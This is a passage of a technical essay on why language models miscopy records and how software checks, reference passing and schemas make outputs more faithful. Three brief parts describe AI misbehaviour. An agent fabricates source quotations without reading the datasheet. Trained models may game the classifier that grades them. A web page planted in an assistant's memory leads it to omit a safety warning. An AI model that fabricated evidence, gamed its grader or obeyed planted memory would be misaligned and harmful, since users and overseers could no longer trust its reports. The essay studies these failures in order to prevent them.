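A model also has to recognise where the source ends. The hardest strings in *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) were one letter repeated up to 3,000 times. Choosing the next letter is trivial, but the model has to keep track of how many letters it has written to stop at the right point.

Guo and colleagues asked versions of Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 to copy three kinds of string: random letters, blocks of about 100 identical letters, and a single repeated letter. The models copied the random strings almost perfectly but often failed on the other two kinds. Given 300 copies of one letter, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote far too many, sometimes stopped early and sometimes returned nothing. It gave 112 empty answers in all, none to random strings. Length alone can't explain this pattern, because all three kinds of string were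 tested at the same lengths.

The paper includes a proof for models with certain simple positional encodings. Once a run of identical tokens is long enough, one more repetition has no effect on the model's prediction, because the computer's rounding removes its contribution. A model of this kind that copies the whole run correctly will therefore continue to repeat the token instead of stopping. The proof doesn't cover RoPE, but small RoPE models had similar trouble in practice. On strings of nearly 2,000 letters, which was within the range of their training, they copied 97% of the random strings and 26% of the strings with a single letter. (The second figure varied widely between training runs.)

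Guo and colleagues' own design gives the model the distance from the start of the string as remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. No two distances below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 have the same four remainders. A two-layer model with this information made no errors on any of the three kinds of string up to 2,000 letters, and very few up to 5,000. At 5,008 letters, its accuracy on random strings fell below 1%. This is good evidence that the model had learned to copy by position, since it failed almost exactly where positions became ambiguous.

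Search results rarely contain hundreds of identical rows, but a database export could include a long run of rows that all read "N/A, N/A, N/A". A model would have to count these rows to reproduce the right number. By analogy with the repeated letters, it might write too few or too many.

### Why long lists are rarely perfect

As with the 15 values in the heat pump list, the chance of a perfect copy falls as a list gets longer, even without repetition. If a model copies each record correctly with probability q, and errors are independent, it copies all N correctly with probability

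P(perfect list) = q^N

The expected number of errors is N × (1 − q). With q = 0.99, the results are:

| Records | Chance of a perfect list | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 |
| 300 | 5% | 3 |

To copy 90% of 300-record lists without any errors, the model would need to copy each record correctly with a probability of about 0.9996, which is about one error in every 2,800 records.

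At the same average accuracy, more lists are perfect when errors cluster in a few answers than when they are scattered across many. A model that lost every record in 1% of its answers and none in the rest would average 99% accuracy, and 99% of its lists would be perfect at any length.

*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides data for checking the formula. The researchers gave 11 open models 100, 300 or 500 numbers, such as 56745205.12641613782888039275, and asked for Python code with a separate variable for each. Software then checked whether every number appeared in the code as an exact string. With 100 numbers, 909 of 2,200 runs (41%) were perfect, but none of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500 numbers were.

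The next table compares the share of perfect runs at 100 numbers with the share that the formula predicts from each model's average accuracy.

| Model | Numbers copied correctly | Perfect runs, predicted | Perfect runs, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.67% | 72% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.69% | 73% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 97.38% | 7% | 94.5% |

The formula works fairly well for Llama 3.3 70B, whose failed runs had about one wrong or missing number each. It is far off for DeepSeek-R1 70B, which nearly always copied everything but lost almost half of the numbers on average when it failed. An average accuracy can therefore reflect either many runs with small errors or a few runs with large ones.

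A constant q also can't explain the results for longer lists. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, was perfect in every run at 100 numbers, but it copied an average of only 74% of the numbers at 300 and 36% at 500. Haque and colleagues conclude that accuracy per number falls as the list grows. They suggest that the model loses track of which numbers it has already written.

However, a limit on output length may explain much of the fall. The best run by gpt-oss-120b contained 269 of 300 numbers in one test and 271 of 500 in another. The best runs by gpt-oss-20b contained 265 and 259. A model that stops at nearly the same point in both lists has probably reached a limit, whether the software set it or the model learned it. Haque and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not analyse the raw outputs, so they can't say how many runs were cut off.

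An output limit less obviously explains the runs that contained none of the numbers, which were 45% of runs at 300 numbers and 57% at 500. Refusals, changes of format or software that shortened the prompt could all produce such runs. The lack of perfect runs at 300 and 500 numbers is therefore weak evidence about copying ability. It also doesn't conflict with the near-perfect copies of random letters in Guo and colleagues' tests, because 3,000 letters are only about as long as 100 of these numbers.

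### Near ties between tokens

Some tokens in a list are much harder to copy than others. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, measured this with the *source margin*. At each step, a model gives every possible token a raw score, called a *logit*, which it then converts into a probability. If x is the next token in the source, the source margin is

Δ = logit(x) − highest logit of any other token

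With a margin of Δ, the source token is e^Δ times as probable as its closest rival. A margin of 5 makes it about 150 times as probable, a margin of 0 makes the two equally probable, and a negative margin means the rival is more probable. Most correctly copied tokens had large positive margins, and the errors clustered near zero.

There were two main kinds of error. In the middle of a passage, the model often scored the source token slightly below another token. In one case, Qwen3-8B changed "IPv" to "Ipv" while copying a random key, although it copied the characters on either side correctly. This error made the text less plausible, since "IPv" is the more familiar spelling, as in IPv4. At the end of a passage, the model sometimes scored the next source token slightly above stopping, so it copied too much.

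A model can also stop too soon. When asked for a full procedure from a scientific paper, one model copied the first sentence but left out the next, "Control cells were transfected with empty vector." The margin turned negative at "Control", just after a full stop. The end of a record in a list might be a similar weak point, because an answer could plausibly end there. These models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause the errors.

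Zhang and colleagues then built CopyGen, an add-on that leaves the model unchanged. When the answer matches a stretch of the source, CopyGen proposes a longer passage to copy and checks it token by token. A small trained component raises or lowers each margin, and CopyGen keeps the passage up to the first token whose adjusted margin isn't positive. The table shows the share of exact copies, averaged over three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

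| Source | Model alone | With CopyGen |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13.7% | 23.6% |
| Scientific papers | 62.3% | 86.4% |
| Code | 76.9% | 82.7% |
| Random keys | 54.5% | 88.4% |
| Average | 51.9% | 70.3% |

The average rose by 18.4 percentage points, a relative gain of about 35%. This supports the idea that small differences between tokens cause many of the errors, because CopyGen can adjust each margin by only a limited amount. Favouring the source by a fixed amount helped much less. Adding 1 to every margin raised Qwen3-8B's average on the first three tasks from 58.0% to 59.5%, while the trained component raised it to 72.9%. A fixed bonus helps the model keep copying through weak points in the middle of a passage, but it also makes the model copy past the end.

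The contract results only partly measure copying, because models also had to find the right clauses and put them into JSON. An exact copy of the wrong passage counted as a failure. DeepSeek V4 Pro copied 99.2% of the random keys exactly but got only 56.0% of the contract tasks right.

### Fluent errors from a failure to copy

A failed copy can be fluent even if the model has no preference for fluent text. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found two kinds of induction head in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. *Token induction heads* copy one token at a time, while *concept induction heads* copy the meaning of a whole word or name, and models also use them to translate.

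When the researchers switched off the token heads in Llama 2 7B, it could no longer copy lists of random tokens, but it still copied lists of English words. Asked to repeat a literary sentence exactly, it paraphrased, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and leaving out "not without pleasure". The model had lost some of its ability to copy word for word, although its training had not changed. A reader who saw only the paraphrase could mistake this loss for an attempt to improve the sentence.

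Nobody has shown that token heads fail in this way in an intact model. If they do, the effect would depend on the field. A model could still paraphrase a title, but it would get a relevance score or an identifier wrong or leave it out, because these can't be paraphrased.

These mechanisms could account for several of the losses in Hoang's flight experiments. Every row of a Frankfurt to Bangkok search contains the same two cities, and many rows probably share airlines and connecting airports, so a model that matches short stretches of text has many chances to continue from the wrong row. More rows mean more chances for error, and if two digits have nearly equal probabilities, the model could write BR68 instead of BR62. This explanation does not require a bias toward tidy tables, but it is untested because Hoang did not examine the model's attention or token probabilities.

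These explanations are less convincing for the five heat pump results. The placeholder "[title unavailable]" occurs only once in that list, so it creates no ambiguous match, and a model with a q of 0.99 would copy all five records 95% of the time. If a model regularly dropped the record with the placeholder and kept the others, a learned habit of leaving out incomplete entries would better explain the omission. A learned habit would also better explain an invented title, since the input contains no other title for that record that the model could copy by mistake.

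The two explanations can also work together. A source margin shows that a rival token was close, but not what made it close. For example, after result 2, the token that begins result 4 could be a strong rival because the model has lost track of its position in the results, or because training has taught it to skip records without titles.

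## What makes outputs more faithful?

The surest way to prevent copying errors is to have software deliver the records directly, so that the model never retypes them. Other remedies are less reliable. A program can find most errors after the model has written its answer, and training can make errors rarer. A schema guarantees only the structure of an answer, and instructing the model to copy accurately doesn't guarantee that it will.

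### Passing records by reference

In the heat pump example, the search tool could store the five records under the identifiers r1 to r5. The model would receive the number of results and the field names, plus the records themselves if it needed to read them. To answer the user, it would write a short command such as "show r1, r2, r3, r4, r5" or "show all". Software would then look up the records and print the table, with "[title unavailable]" and the score of 0.31 exactly as the search engine returned them.

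This leaves the model much less to copy. At 98% accuracy per item, the chance of an error-free answer rises from 74% for all 15 values to 90% for five identifiers and 98% for a single command. The model can still leave r3 out of the command, or add a condition that the user didn't ask for, such as a score above 0.5, which would hide result 5. It can't change 0.31 to 0.81 in the table, though it could in a sentence beside the table.

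Side-channel delivery greatly improved Hoang's flight assistant, and most of the remaining failures came from wrong filter settings. In three cases, the model chose the right filter, but the search had returned too few flights, so the software couldn't pass on the missing ones.

Data can also move between two programs without the model copying it out. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, a post from November 2025, describes an assistant that has to attach a meeting transcript to a customer record. With ordinary tool calls, the transcript enters the model's context, and the model writes it all out again in the second call. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens. The model can instead write a short program that fetches the transcript and saves it to the record. The software can also replace email addresses with tags such as "[EMAIL_1]" before the model sees them, and put the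 real addresses back in the next call.

Anthropic suggests that models may make more mistakes when they copy large documents between calls, but the post is mainly about cost and does not measure accuracy. In another of its examples, a program selects the pending orders from a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows and shows the model only their number and the first five. If the user wanted every pending order, the program would have to send them all directly to the user, because the model has seen only five. The post also warns that code written by a model needs a secure environment, resource limits and monitoring.

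### When an agent has to read stored results

Keeping results out of the prompt can make an agent less accurate when it needs to read a value from them. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* using PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. Agents ran simulations to answer 158 multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the simulator's report went straight into the prompt. In another, the agent received an outline of the report and had to open the lines it wanted.

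With the outline, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 for GPT-5.2, but only the GPT-5.1 drop was statistically significant after correcting for the five models tested. GPT-5.4 and two Claude models showed no clear change.

PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 of the agents' simulations. For each numeric question, they checked whether the agent had computed the right value, whether it had seen that value, and whether it had answered with it.

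| Model and delivery | Never opened the report | Computed the right value | Saw it, if computed | Answered with it, if seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, report in prompt | 0% | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1, outline | 53.0% | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.2, report in prompt | 0% | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2, outline | 60.3% | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |

The agents computed the right value about as often with either form of delivery. Multiplying the last three columns gives the share of runs in which the agent computed, saw and used the value. For GPT-5.2, that share falls from about 60% to 47%.

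The loss came from which file the agents read. They could ask the simulator to write selected values to a second file, which showed more digits than the report. With the outline, they often read only this second file. In one case, the pH was 2.751 in the report and 2.75065 in the second file. The agent cut off the last digits instead of rounding and chose the wrong option, 2.750. GPT-5.2 chose the cut-off value in 26 of the 35 cases where it was a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in one of its own 35 cases.

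To rule out differences between simulations, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2's runs after the first successful simulation and continued each one with the report in the prompt and, separately, with the outline. The model answered 71.2% of questions correctly with the report and 61.8% with the outline.

Telling the agents that the report was the authoritative source solved most of the problem. GPT-5.2 then opened the report every time and answered correctly in 98.8% of the cases where it saw the right value. An instruction to round correctly did not help. Putting the report into the prompt whenever it was under 100,000 characters worked about as well as naming the file. The answer options often differed only in the last digit, so losing a digit was unusually likely to cause a wrong answer. However, any agent that can choose between two copies of its data could read the less suitable one.

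### Checking the output by program

If the model does have to write out the records, for example in an email, a program can compare its text with the input. Some errors can be found only if the input describes its own gaps. Suppose the search engine found 40 documents about heat pumps but returned only five. Its reply could include a total, a flag that shows whether the list is complete, and a reason code for each empty field. With one of the five records shown, it might look like this:

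```
{
  "total": 40,
  "returned": 5,
  "complete": false,
  "records": [
    {"id": "r3", "title": null, "title_reason": "fetch_failed",
     "date": "2025-01-19", "score": 0.84}
  ]
}
```

The code "fetch_failed" means the document may have a title that the software could not get. A different code, such as "not_applicable", would mean the document has no title. Software could print a fixed phrase for each code, so the model would not have to choose between "title unavailable" and "untitled".

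The next table shows which errors each check would catch if the user had asked for all five results with every field. The value check compares each output record's fields with those of the input record that has the same identifier.

| Error | Row count | Identifiers | Values | Total and completeness flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result 3 left out | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Result 3 left out, result 4 listed twice | No | Yes | No | No |
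| Score of result 5 left out or changed to 0.81 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Invented title for result 3 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Search engine returned 5 of 40 matches | No | No | No | Yes |

The program has to count the table's rows itself, since models sometimes state the right number in a summary and then leave out records. But a table with the right number of rows can still contain the wrong records. After submitting the flight study, Hoang discovered that its scoring could treat an answer as perfect if it had the right number of flights, even if some were the wrong ones. Rescoring by exact sets of flights slightly lowered the retyping version's results and barely changed the side-channel version's.

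A completeness flag is useful only if something acts on it. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, examined logs from software that connects coding agents to services such as issue trackers. Replies to some kinds of request often exceeded the agents' limit of 8,000 tokens, but no agent in these logs ever asked for the rest, though all could have. The researchers did not find the same total absence of follow-up requests in two other sets of logs. It is still safer for software to fetch the remaining records, or to tell the user that the list is incomplete, than to rely on the model to act on the flag.

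Asking a model to fix an output that failed a check can also make the output worse. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, asked models to extract lists, such as the requests in an email, from 558 documents. The schema sometimes required more items than the document contained. When a list is too short, many software libraries send the model the validation error and ask again. With Qwen3.5-9B, this raised the share of lists padded with extra items from 10.0% to 69.0%.

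Most of the entries added as padding were real text that didn't belong in the list. From an email with a single request, Qwen3.5-9B returned three, including the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan". About half of the added entries would pass a check for whether they appear in the source. A program that relays records can avoid this problem because it has the correct count. It can list the missing identifiers in its error message or insert the missing records itself.

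### Training models to cite table cells

Training can make a model's statements follow the data more closely, but it can't guarantee that any particular answer is faithful. *RSAT* (Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, 2026) trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions about tables. The models had to write their reasoning as JSON and cite, by row and column number, the cells that supported each step.

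In the first phase, the models imitated 1,000 examples written by Claude Opus 4.5. A program had checked that these were valid JSON and cited cells that existed, but not that the cells supported the reasoning. The second phase used reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and the training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was

R = R_answer + 0.3 × R_cite + 0.5 × R_faith + 0.2 × R_short + R_format

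- R_answer measures word overlap with the correct answer.
- R_cite is the share of cited cells that exist in the table.
- R_faith is the average probability, according to an entailment classifier, that the cited cells support each step.
- R_short gives full credit to steps that cite up to three cells, and none to steps that cite eight or more.
- R_format is −1 if the output is not valid JSON and 0 otherwise.

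After the first phase, nearly all outputs had the right format, but the average faithfulness score across the six models was only 0.224. It rose to 0.826 after the second phase. The smallest Llama model improved least, reaching 0.480. For two of the larger models, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy also repeated the second phase without the faithfulness reward.

| Training | Qwen 7B, faithfulness | Qwen 7B, answer F1 | Llama 8B, faithfulness | Llama 8B, answer F1 |
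|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 0.234 | 0.576 | 0.288 | 0.555 |
| Both phases | 0.977 | 0.619 | 0.972 | 0.647 |
| Both phases, no faithfulness reward | 0.117 | 0.635 | 0.031 | 0.638 |

Without that reward, the models still answered about as well and cited real cells, but the cells rarely supported the text. Adding the citations afterwards was not workable for these small models. When they first answered freely and then had to cite cells for their reasoning, only 12.7% of the outputs had a valid format.

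The same classifier provided both the reward and the final score, so the models may have learned to score well with the classifier rather than to use the right cells. People have not yet checked the results. The outputs also became shorter, falling from about 250 tokens to between 71 and 211, depending on the model, and some models wrote only one step of reasoning. The faithfulness score, like groundedness, doesn't penalise omissions.

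R_short, the reward for citing few cells, would discourage relaying, because a step that reported all 15 values in the heat pump list would cite 15 cells and get no credit. Training for relaying could instead reward item recall and field fidelity, which software can calculate from the input without a classifier. Small trained components can also help with exact copying, as CopyGen showed.

### Constraining the format

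Many systems enforce a schema through *constrained decoding*. At each step, software rules out every token that would break the schema and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. If P(y) is the probability that the model would write a permitted answer y without the constraint, its probability with the constraint is

P_c(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Here Z_t is the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens at step t. Z_t cannot exceed 1, so the constraint never makes a permitted answer less likely. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove that a constraint cannot reduce accuracy if the prompt stays the same and the schema permits the correct answer.

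But the constraint also makes wrong answers more likely if they fit the schema. Suppose a model about to write the score of result 5 gives a probability of 0.6 to "0.31", 0.2 to "0.81" and 0.2 to the word "low". A schema that requires a number rules out "low". Dividing the other two probabilities by 0.8 raises them to 0.75 and 0.25, so the right score and the wrong one both become more likely. A list that omits one of the five results also fits the schema, unless the schema requires five.

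Small models can be much less accurate when software forces their output to fit a schema. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter model turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. It got 91.5% of the entries right when the prompt asked for JSON, but 48.0% when software enforced the schema. All of the entries fitted the schema in both conditions, so a format check would have shown no difference. Nearly all the extra errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

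Nguyen and colleagues' proof makes this result surprising. If the model's entries already fitted the schema, the constraint should have had almost nothing to rule out. The software that enforced the schema may have added another constraint, such as a fixed order of fields, but Ray did not isolate the cause. The models in the study had at most 3 billion parameters, and one of them became more accurate under a schema.

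Other evidence suggests that most of the drop in accuracy comes from asking for a format rather than enforcing it. In *The Format Tax* (2026), of the questions that models had answered correctly in free form, they got 24.1% wrong when the prompt only asked for a format and 25.9% wrong when software enforced it. Nguyen and colleagues tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and format were the same.

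These were mostly reasoning tasks, where a model may need to work through the problem before answering. Ray advises letting the model solve the problem freely and applying the schema afterwards. A model that only relays records has little reasoning to do, so the losses may be smaller.

A schema can improve relaying more if it restricts the values as well as the format. Nguyen and colleagues found the most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, when the schema also ruled out impossible answers. For the heat pump search, software could create a schema that accepts only the identifiers r1 to r5. This would prevent the model from inventing an identifier, but it could still leave one out.

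### A schema that stopped a model from reading

The proof that constraints do no harm holds only if the schema permits everything the model needs to write. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) describe a case where it did not. At the chip maker Infineon, they were testing agents that extract values from the datasheets of electronic components, and they attached a schema to every request to get well-formed answers. With Anthropic's models, the schema applied only to the final answer. On the server that ran a Qwen model, it applied from the first token of every turn and ruled out the token that begins a tool call.

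With a schema imposed on the whole response, the model never opened a datasheet. It filled in the schema anyway, with correct values and made-up quotations from the source. Every answer passed the accuracy check because the values were correct, and the problem was found only when someone read the log of tool calls. Ye and Lin fixed it by having the model submit its answer through a tool call instead.

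They then wrote two rules to detect similar failures from the log. One flags a correct answer if the agent never navigated the datasheet, and the other if the agent navigated it but never searched its text or extracted a table. The rules raised no false alarms on 207 normal extractions. They also caught all 50 failures that the researchers had created by withholding those tools, but this was certain in advance because the rules check for exactly those tools.

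Ye and Lin also tested what the rules would miss, using 100 runs in which the tools returned either nothing or the datasheet of a different component. The agents gave an answer in only eight runs, and all eight answers were wrong. Six were accurate readings of the wrong datasheet. A log of tool calls can show that an agent opened a document, but someone still has to check that it was the right one.

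### Asking for completeness

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to list every record, including those with missing fields. No published study seems to have measured how well this works. The closest evidence comes from Barali and Paudel, who tested several ways of asking for a number of items.

Letting models leave gaps when a document has too few items helps, but they often fill the gaps anyway. When the request gave no number, eight models returned more items than the document contained in 34.5% of cases. That share rose to 55.4% when the schema in the prompt showed a minimum that the document couldn't meet. Telling the models to list all available items if there were fewer removed the increase on average, but the models then missed more of the real items. When software enforced the minimum, 90.1% of lists had too many items, and letting the models write "N/A" reduced that to 51.0%.

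Asking for a minimum number of items did not lengthen the lists when the document already contained enough items. This suggests that a developer who knows there are five search results can ask for "all five" with little risk that the model will pad the list, but it doesn't show that the model would leave out fewer results.

Fixing the flight assistant's prompt made invented flights rarer, but the model still returned shortened lists and wrong sets of flights. In the simulator study, telling the agents which file to read helped, but telling them to round more carefully did not. Instructions may therefore work better when they change what the model reads than when they ask for greater care.

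### When the user wants less

Leaving records out helps when the user asks for the best two results or a short answer, but the user may not know that something important is missing. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) studied this risk with 100 everyday questions on topics like health, money and safety. The assistant's stored notes about the user sometimes included "Prefers short, simple answers". The answers were free text, and two judge models checked them for information that could change the user's decision or protect them.

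Without that note, 4% to 16% of answers lacked at least one such item, depending on the model. With it, 12% to 64% did, and most of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. In one scenario, a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator out of the rain. After a web page had planted a preference for brief answers without warnings in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the model answered "Under an eave or awning" and left out the danger of carbon monoxide. Under the ordinary preference for short answers, the same model kept the warning about distance from the house in a 23-word answer, so brevity did not require the omission.

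Cahyono then instructed the models to keep any information that could affect the decision and to say in one line if they had left out details. Undisclosed omissions fell to between 2% and 8% of answers. However, the models often disclosed an omission without restoring the missing content. Gemini's answers still lacked an important item 58% of the time, compared with 68% before the instruction. In four of the five models, a two-stage method restored more of the content. The model first listed one to three essential points without seeing the user's preferences, then adapted the answer to those preferences.

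Omissions are easier to disclose when the context is structured, because software can count the records and check which ones the answer includes. If the heat pump assistant hid two results, the software could add a line such as "Showing 3 of 5 results. Hidden: one with no title available, one with a relevance score below 0.5." It could take the reasons from the filter settings and offer a button that shows the full list. If the model, rather than a filter, chose the results, the model would have to explain the choice, but software could still supply the counts.
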